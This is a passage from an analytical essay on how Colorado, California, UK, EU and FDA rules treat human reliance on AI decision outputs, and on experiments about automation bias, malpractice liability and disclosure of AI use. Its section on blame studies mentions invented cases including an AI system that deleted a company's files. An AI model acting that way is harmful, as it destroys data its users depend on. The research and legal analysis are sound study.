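Colorado offers this review to people after a decision has gone against them. Having a human check the output does not by itself exempt a decision from the Act. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of an employer that has two people review an AI system's promotion recommendations. The employer must still tell an employee who is denied promotion about the automated system. The draft also says a deployer breaks the disclosure rule if it cannot explain how the output influenced the decision.

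### Colorado's unfinished rules

The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights before 1 January 2027, and may also clarify what "materially influence" means. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of that clarification. Under the first, an output is too minor to count only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it can also be too minor if other information played a "significantly larger role", which would exempt more companies.

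Both versions contained the same presumption. The law would assume material influence if three things were true:

- the output was about the person concerned;
- the decider reviewed it, or it screened the information she saw;
- it was consistent with the outcome.

The company could then try to prove otherwise, and the versions differed on how. The first gave the example of a decider who had recorded an independent judgement before the output became available to her. Such a record would distinguish Dr Osei, who made up her mind before opening the AI result, from Dr Lund, who did not. Under the second, the test was whether the decider had reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and whether she had the authority and knowledge to decide for herself. A loan officer who reads the whole file, hesitates and then goes along with the score could meet that test and appear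 independent, even though she relied on the score.

The department chose the second version. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, supports that choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, but objects that the revised draft of 6 October kept the presumption. He argues that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" and "penalizes accuracy" because it applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the software.

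Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove reliance, but a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the company has that evidence. The better argument against the presumption is the burden it creates. If the software is usually right, a careful reviewer will usually agree with it, and her employer will need proof of her independence in most of her cases. The presumption also doesn't cover cases where the final decision relies on one part of an output but rejects the rest.

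Crenshaw also says the draft's rule on human review goes further than the statute, which he says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the output.

At the public hearing on 26 October, business groups urged the attorney general to revisit the rules and complained about the tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations urged him to strengthen them. The rules were still a draft when comments closed that day.

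Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the AI developer xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier Colorado law and that enforcement is suspended. The governor signed the new Act a month after xAI sued, so the suit cannot have begun as a challenge to that Act, and pausing the law it replaced would not necessarily delay it. The attorney general's office appears to expect to enforce the new Act. Crenshaw quotes the office's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

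### Human involvement as a way out: California and the UK

California's rules on automated decision-making also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only when a business uses an output to make a significant decision "without human involvement", as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

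A business that meets this three-part test is outside the rules, even if the score influences the reviewer. She could read each file, understand the score, have full authority and follow the score every time. In Colorado, the score would probably still count as a material influence. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) called Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" than California's and asked the attorney general to tighten it.

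California also exempts smaller businesses. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the rules cover a company only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no such exemption, and its Act applies to nonprofits too.

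Businesses covered by the California rules must give notice before using the technology and answer requests about how it produced a particular result. They must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Hiring is exempt from this last duty if the tool only assesses whether applicants can do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The business first decides whether its reviewers meet the test, but the state's privacy regulator and attorney general can later disagree.

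The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 from the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify by regulation which situations qualify.

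The UK regulates significant automated decisions less strictly than the EU. Companies can now generally make them, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They have to tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. British courts can take account of the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. It is therefore unsettled whether a credit agency is itself making a decision when it produces a score that a British lender follows closely.

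### Tests based on what the developer intended

The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words as Colorado's law for a different purpose. It lists "high-risk" uses, including hiring and credit scoring, that bring extra duties such as risk management, human oversight and logging. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome" of decisions, and fits one of four descriptions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

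The developer makes this assessment before selling the system and has to document it. Regulators can overrule the developer, but they also judge the system by what it is for. An applicant-ranking tool is therefore high-risk even in an office where every recruiter ignores it. A tool sold as merely preparatory might avoid the high-risk classification even if its users follow it without thinking.

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closer to a reliance rule. If a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly and adversely affects someone, that person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role. The article does not require the decision to be based "solely" on the output, so human involvement does not automatically exempt the deployer. The Act does not specify how heavily the decision must rely on the output.

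The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 applies only to systems classified as high-risk, so a rejected applicant probably can't make much use of it before then.

US law on medical software refers explicitly to reliance. Congress has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, so its developers avoid FDA regulation. One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to "rely primarily" on it. In its January 2026 guidance on this condition, the FDA asks developers to describe the software's inputs, logic and validation in terms a clinician can follow, and doubts that clinicians can review advice independently when a decision is urgent.

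A developer can meet this criterion by showing the reasons for each recommendation, even if the doctor never reads them. The brain-scan software in the CT case would fail an earlier condition, which excludes software that analyses medical images.

### One recruiter and 500 applicants

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications. An AI system ranks them by predicted performance, and a recruiter opens the top 20, interviews five applicants and hires one. Nobody reads the other 480 applications, including that of Ms Adeyemi, who ranks 300th. Mr Novak ranks 15th, and the recruiter reads his application carefully before rejecting him. Each row of the table assumes that the employer is somewhere the statute applies and meets any size threshold.

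| Law | Threshold | Who has the main duty | Ms Adeyemi (300th, unread) | Mr Novak (15th, read) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decision, or a score another firm draws strongly on | Employer, or the firm that supplied the ranking | Probably applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| Colorado | More than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome | Employer | Applies | Arguable |
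| California | No human involvement | Employer | Applies, perhaps without an opt-out or appeal | Doesn't apply if the recruiter passes the three-part test |
| UK | No meaningful human involvement | Employer | Probably applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Listed use, unless the exception fits | Developer | System is high-risk | System is high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decision on the basis of high-risk output | Employer | Right to an explanation | Arguable |
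| FDA criterion | Clinician can't independently review the basis | Developer | Not medical | Not medical |

Nobody read Ms Adeyemi's application, so it is hard to know whether the ranking made a difference to her. The employer might say it made none, since someone ranked 300th would never have got the job. But if the recruiter had picked 20 applications at random, hers would have had a 4 percent chance of being read, and the ranking reduced that chance to zero.

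Colorado's August draft covers her case because its presumption includes outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees. The employer would struggle to rebut the presumption under the second version, because it reviewed no other information about her. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, argues that automatically sorting cases out for human review does not materially influence a decision. That argument is more persuasive for the 20 applications that the software sent to a human than for the 480 that it kept from human review.

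It is harder to tell whether the Colorado presumption applies to Mr Novak. The ranking helped him by getting his application read, and his rejection seems inconsistent with a place in the top 3 percent, which would mean the presumption does not arise. But the recruiter could also see 14 names above his, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* says the presumption applies when a recruiter hires from the top of a ranked list. If she chose the first-ranked applicant partly because of the ranking, the ranking also counted against Mr Novak, however carefully she read his application.

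The FDA's criterion doesn't legally apply to hiring, but the reasoning behind it shows what is wrong with the recruiter's method. She could perhaps examine why the system ranked Mr Novak 15th, but she can't question why it ranked Ms Adeyemi 300th because she never sees Ms Adeyemi's application.

An employer that wants to avoid the California or UK rules could tell the recruiter to open the remaining 480 applications for five seconds each, which would take 40 minutes. This would be nominal review, in which a person signs off to satisfy a rule on paper without examining the case. It should not satisfy either law, since California requires analysis and the UK requires meaningful involvement. But unless the employer's system records how long each application stayed open, a regulator would see only that a trained recruiter with full authority had looked at all 500 and agreed with the software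 about 480 of them.

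## How readily people follow wrong advice

A recruiter could agree with the software about 480 applicants without ever deciding to trust it. Negligence law can hold people responsible for things they did not choose to do. A driver who fails to notice a red light is at fault because drivers who pay reasonable attention do notice red lights. A duty that begins at reliance can seem unfair to people who never chose to rely, but it could be justified in the same way if people who take reasonable care can usually avoid following wrong advice. Psychologists began testing this in the 1990s with simulated flights, and doctors have since taken part in similar experiments with AI.

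### Errors of commission and omission

Skitka divides the errors into two kinds in *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments her group ran with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. People make an error of commission when they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated system did not detect it. Dr Lund made an error of omission when she typed "no bleeding" because the AI had found none. She would have made an error of commission if the software had flagged a bleed in a healthy brain and she had reported it.

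In one of the experiments, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

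Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each error by checking the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Students who used the aid still responded correctly to more events, about 89 of the 100, compared with 84 for those who worked alone. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it caught 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent. But students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

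Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, some flying alone and some in pairs. One group was told in training that they *must* verify every instruction from the aid, and half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced either kind of error. Adding a second crew member didn't either, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. Only training that explained the two kinds of error and how to prevent them helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training and 3.31 after the "must verify" training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

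This is discouraging for lawmakers, because a legal duty to check AI advice looks a lot like the "must verify" training. Both require people to check the advice without making it easier to do so. A hospital that responds by requiring a second signature may not gain much either.

### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

The students were amateurs, but Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested professionals in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, and rate how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

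Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

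These numbers probably do not carry over directly to hospitals. The suggestions did not come from an AI system, so the wrong ones may not resemble the mistakes that real software makes. The error rate of 30 percent was also very high. Radiologists who used a system that bad for months would presumably learn to doubt it, but these had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Some of them might also have misjudged some of those 12 mammograms on their own. The experiment did not test this, because it compared correct suggestions only with wrong ones and included no readings without suggestions.

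*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. In some cases, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. For those cases, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. This suggests experts can resist a false alarm, although the groups were tiny, with nine readers spread over three levels of experience.

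Wrong advice may be harder to resist when the software flags nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly failed to flag a cancer. Readers' eyes also settled on those images less often and for less time, so at least part of the error happened before they judged what the image showed. A radiologist could be influenced in this way and still sincerely believe, like Dr Lund, that she had decided for herself.

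People also rely on AI advice consciously. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why trainee radiologists changed a rating after they saw AI output. The reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing to something the trainee had overlooked, the trainee trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When trainees kept their rating but became more or less confident in it, the main reason was trust in the AI. Under this report's definition, a trainee who spots a real tumour because the AI pointed to it has relied on the AI as much as one who defers to it. The two would have to count differently under a duty of care, because the first trainee went back to the image and the second may not have.

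### Doctors using language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a diagnosis and explain it fluently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how doctors respond when such advice is wrong. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional resources and choose whether to use recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

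Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for doctors who received flawed recommendations in three of the six cases. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group. These figures average all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the gaps on the other three were about twice as large.

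The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70 percent of participants in each group chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. This is the best support in these experiments for treating reliance as deliberate, since the doctors were trained to know the risk and chose to open the recommendation anyway. But choosing to consult ChatGPT is different from failing to spot its mistake, and a careful doctor might reasonably consult it. The trial also had no group without AI. It shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but doctors with no advice might have scored no better than those who received the flawed version.

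*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between thirteen family doctors in Spain and simulated patients voiced by a language model. The researchers chose difficult cases. In 140 randomly selected consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. In the other 120, the assistant also listened and generated diagnoses, but the doctor did not see them.

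The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and in 29 of those (57 percent) the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. The suggestion was also wrong in 47 of the consultations where it was hidden, and in 19 of those (40 percent) the doctor made the same mistake. The 57 percent is therefore weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks on its own.

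This may be partly because the assistant worked only from the conversation. A doctor who asked about the wrong illness could have led both herself and the software to the same wrong answer. If 40 percent of the 51 doctors would have made the mistake anyway, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened without the advice, and the advice caused about eight. That estimate is uncertain because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The adjusted difference could plausibly have been anything from slightly below zero to 37 percentage points.

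All 29 would look alike in a lawsuit. A court that inferred reliance from agreement, as the New Jersey judges did in *Skounakis*, might be wrong about most of them.

The assistant also helped doctors include the correct diagnosis in their top three, which they did in an estimated 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent without it. Nearly all of the gain came in the harder cases, and doctors did slightly better unaided in the easiest quarter of cases. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, but the team published its data and code.

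### How the presentation of advice changes the result

A developer can present the same diagnosis in several ways. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

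Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. The plain diagnosis and the ranked list did not produce a statistically significant improvement. When GPT-4 got both the diagnosis and the explanation wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the list's wrong first answer 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.6 percent for those who saw the plain diagnosis and 30.4 percent for those who saw the step-by-step reasoning.

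Spitzer and colleagues think that a list of five diagnoses makes doctors less likely to consider others. That may be part of the reason, but it cannot be all of it. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the correct one was further down the list.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's mistakes. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice just as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw almost no explanation. The reasoning format did better than the plain diagnosis because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept its correct answers. This fits the earlier research that *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes, in which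 explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

The 80 percent figure should also be treated with caution. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, so one or two unusual cases could shift the percentages a lot. Spitzer and colleagues also counted a radiologist as following the advice whenever the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, which can happen without any reliance, as the Spanish experiment shows.

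Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with the help of AI. When the AI was wrong, fluent explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21 percent. The doctors' accuracy held steady, but even they deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

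That is another argument for having Dr Lund record her own reading first. This habit protects a doctor from wrong advice, but it may also make her slower to accept correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early but had little effect once doctors had formed a hypothesis.

Doctors already reject a lot of correct advice. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in the experiment on formats. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, doctors without it 74 percent, and the model alone 92 percent. An article in Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more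 accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do this most. A duty that made doctors warier of all advice could therefore hurt some patients while protecting others.

Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems fair. The experiments make it very likely that wrong advice leads some professionals to make errors they would otherwise have avoided, but none gives a rate that a court could apply to a particular doctor. The language models used in them are also well behind current ones. Better models should cause less harm in total because they give wrong advice less often, but doctors who rarely see mistakes have less reason to check for them.

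### The moral crumple zone

If software makes even trained people look less carefully, it may be wrong to blame them for what they miss. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this objection its best-known name, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

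Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to liability. His main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its automated system failed to classify her correctly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin sees the driver's distraction as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that usually works.

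The argument is stronger than the example of the driver, since most people would say that the driver could have left the show off. The students in the simulated flights are better evidence. They were busy with the task the whole time and knew the aid could fail, but they still missed events that students without the aid almost never missed.

Htin also points out that a hospital may buy software because it detects patterns too subtle for people to see, in which case a doctor cannot check its findings by looking harder. Htin adds that some decision-makers face blame whatever they do. If a social worker overrides a risk score and a child is hurt, people will say she ignored the data, but if she follows a biased score, they will say she enforced the bias.

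A duty that begins at reliance is especially open to this objection, because it would apply most often where the software influences people most. Developers and hospitals also have some control over how often radiologists follow wrong advice, because they, not the radiologists, choose whether it comes as a ranked list. If that choice can move the rate even roughly as much as in the experiment on formats, from about 30 to 80 percent, it probably matters more than how conscientious the individual radiologist is. Deployers also decide whether staff learn about automation bias, the one kind of training that helped the students.

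The person deciding still has some control. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating despite a wrong suggestion almost half of the time, and inexperienced ones did so a fifth of the time. Since some people can resist wrong advice, the objection supports adding duties for developers and deployers more than it supports excusing the radiologist. It is strongest for errors of omission, where the software gives her nothing to question.

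### Whether accountability makes people check

Defenders of a reliance rule can reply that people who know they will have to answer for following wrong advice may check it more carefully, which would give them more control than the critics assume. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports Dratsch's similar suggestion that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. His experiment did not test this, but earlier experiments did.

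Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). They studied two groups of participants and found a benefit among those who saw themselves as accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed this up in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again using simulated flights, and made different participants accountable for different parts of the task. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Accountability for a narrower part of the job, such as speed, did not have the same benefit.

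The result is encouraging because accountability worked when telling people to verify had not. It also suggests that people can avoid some of these errors with effort, which is what a duty of care assumes. But it matters what people are held accountable for. A hospital that holds its radiologists accountable for how many scans they read in an hour is probably making them check less.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did better, but the researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data. They had not assigned anyone to feel accountable, so it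 may simply be that careful pilots are more likely to feel that way.

The difference may arise because pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so a researcher's instruction adds little. Doctors and lawyers are more like the pilots than the students, since they can already face negligence claims and professional discipline. Another duty might not make them more careful. It could have more effect on recruiters or loan officers, who seldom have to justify individual decisions to anyone outside the company.

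Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often leads people to work harder and decide better, but that anticipating what a third party would prefer can make their decisions worse. A doctor who expects a jury to side with an AI might follow its advice even if she believes it is wrong.

These experiments are limited evidence of how a law would affect people's use of AI advice. Wilkins finds "surprisingly little research" on how accountability works when people deal with automated systems, and the three language-model experiments with doctors did not vary accountability. Participants in the simulated flights knew beforehand that they would have to answer for their performance soon afterwards, whereas a radiologist faces a lawsuit only if a patient is injured and sues, perhaps years later. The participants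 who improved were also accountable for being right, while under a reliance rule people are accountable for having used the advice. The computer recorded every response, so those participants could do better only by making fewer mistakes, but a radiologist can often escape a reliance rule by leaving the AI out of her report.

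## What the decider risks by following, overriding or hiding AI advice

A radiologist who can leave the AI out of her report can follow its advice openly, follow it secretly, or override it. Legal scholars first studied the choice between following and overriding, and some expected malpractice law to push doctors towards overriding unusual advice.

### The prediction about unusual advice

In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen considered eight situations in which a doctor uses medical AI. They concluded that under American law the doctor would be liable only if she departed from the standard of care (roughly, what competent doctors normally do) and this injured the patient. Ridley quotes them in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* as saying that the "safest" way to use AI was therefore "as a confirmatory tool".

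Suppose the software recommends five times the usual dose of a cancer drug. A doctor who gives the usual dose can defend herself by pointing to normal practice, even if the software was right and the cancer spreads. If she gives the higher dose and it harms the patient, normal practice counts against her. Price and colleagues thought this could harm patients, because software that is better than doctors will sometimes recommend something they wouldn't choose, and doctors who fear a lawsuit may reject the recommendations that would have helped.

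The prediction is about a legal rule that jurors usually apply in the United States. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested what jurors might do in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), using a story adapted from Price and colleagues. In the story, a hospital routinely uses a system called Oncology-AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. For a patient with ovarian cancer, it recommends either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient. In March 2020, American adults each read one of the four versions and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

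Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 for accepting standard advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. For unusual advice, the averages were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting.

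A doctor who rejects standard advice gives the unusual dose, so these averages mix the effect of the AI with the effect of the dose. Breaking the averages down by the dose the doctor gave separates the two effects.

| Participants | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2020 | Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 |
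| US adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults, 2023 | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults, 2023 | Unusual | 4.80 | 4.73 |

The last two columns differ, so the standard of care was not all that mattered. The AI's support added 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose the doctor chose. Choosing the standard dose added less, 0.68 points in 2020 and 0.29 in 2023. American participants cared about normal practice, but they cared more about whether the AI agreed with the doctor. German adults gave more weight to the dose.

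Price and colleagues expected a doctor to be safer from liability if she rejected unusual AI advice. But in 2020, Americans rated accepting such advice as significantly more reasonable than rejecting it, and in 2023 they saw no significant difference.

Tacconelli and colleagues go further and call the 2023 ratings for accepting and rejecting unusual advice statistically equivalent. But their test counts any gap under half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points in the American sample, as equivalent. That margin is larger than the 0.71-point penalty for rejecting standard advice, which they treat as important. A safer conclusion is that any difference is probably small, since the data are compatible with anything from 0.14 points in favour of rejecting to 0.41 in favour of accepting.

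They also present their American results as a replication. The four versions came out in the same order, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Perhaps Americans were less impressed by AI in 2023 than in 2020. The two teams also used different survey companies, which may have recruited different kinds of people.

German courts do not use lay juries in malpractice cases, and judges there often follow the opinion of a court-appointed medical expert, so the German doctors are the more relevant group for that country. They were more lenient overall, with average ratings of 6.03 for accepting standard advice, 5.31 for rejecting it and 5.79 for rejecting unusual advice. They considered accepting standard advice and accepting unusual advice about equally reasonable. All of them worked at university hospitals, and few may have had the courtroom experience of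 a typical expert witness.

In every version of the story, the treatment harmed the patient, so advice the doctor accepted was always wrong. Tobia and colleagues point out that advice the doctor rejected was correct. Participants were therefore comparing a doctor who shared the software's mistake with one who ignored correct advice. They never judged a doctor who overrode wrong advice, and real jurors seldom will, because her patient usually has nothing to sue about. The ratings are evidence of how a doctor would fare once sued, but not of whether following the advice makes a lawsuit less likely.

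The experiments also left out the judge. If nobody disputes that a doctor gave standard care, an American judge can end the case before a jury hears it, and most claims settle anyway. So Price and colleagues could be right about the clearest cases even though jurors would see them differently. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that confirming a doctor's own judgement remains the safest use of AI "for now".

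### When jurors learn what the AI found

The brain-scan experiments make overriding look even riskier. In the study that Brown University describes, published by Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 people judged a case in which a radiologist had missed either the brain bleed or a chest abnormality. For the brain bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if the AI had found it, compared with 56 percent if no AI was used and half if the AI had missed it too.

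Some participants also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "nothing abnormal" results that are wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, learning this rate reduced the share of participants who sided with the patient from half to one-third. They may have reasoned that if a system with a known and presumably low error rate missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they hear that it makes mistakes, but that doesn't explain this drop, because this radiologist had agreed with the AI.

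These figures suggest that a radiologist who misses a bleed is better off if the AI missed it too than if she had used no AI. She is worst off if the AI correctly flagged the bleed and she overrode it, so the override is the fact she would most want to keep from a jury.

She can reduce that risk with a double read, first without the AI result and then with it. In the later experiment, this cut the share of participants siding with the patient from 74.7 to 52.9 percent. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the one for cases without AI, but the comparison is loose because the figure without AI comes from different participants in the earlier experiment.

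A double read protects a doctor who sticks to her opinion, but when the AI misses an abnormality, it could provide the best evidence against a doctor who changes hers. If Dr Lund's first entry had been "possible bleed" and her final report "no bleeding", the record would show that she relied on the AI and that she had been right before she did.

### What happens when jurors blame the AI

A decider who admits relying on AI may hope that the jury will blame the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American adults to divide fault in invented cases among the victim, the company that ran the AI system, the person who used it and the AI itself. The cases included a faked kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a company's files. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault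 in at least one case.

A court can't hold an AI liable, because software is not a legal person and has no money. So Nguyen and colleagues told participants that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Three participants had given identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The first moved all 15 points to the company. The second spread them in proportion to the existing shares, which gave the victim 12 percent, the company 47 and the user 41. The third reduced the company's share to 30 percent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

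In 48 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the user's share of the blame rose noticeably once the AI was no longer an option, sometimes along with the victim's. Much of this rise came from participants scaling up their original shares, and users ended up with more than their proportionate share in only 16 of the 95 answers where Nguyen and colleagues could calculate it. The users had prompted the AI themselves, so these cases are only a rough guide to how jurors would treat a radiologist who saw a flag. Still, a decider who persuades jurors that the software was to blame may be assigned some of that blame herself.

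### What openness costs at work

Most decisions never lead to a lawsuit, so a decider also has to think about colleagues, clients and managers. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and in every one, participants had less trust in people or organisations that disclosed using AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned the professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

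*The transparency dilemma* reports experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, even when they said a human had reviewed the output or when disclosure was required. Trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the AI use. A person who is certain that others will find out is therefore better off disclosing it herself, but one who expects nobody to find out has a reason to stay quiet.

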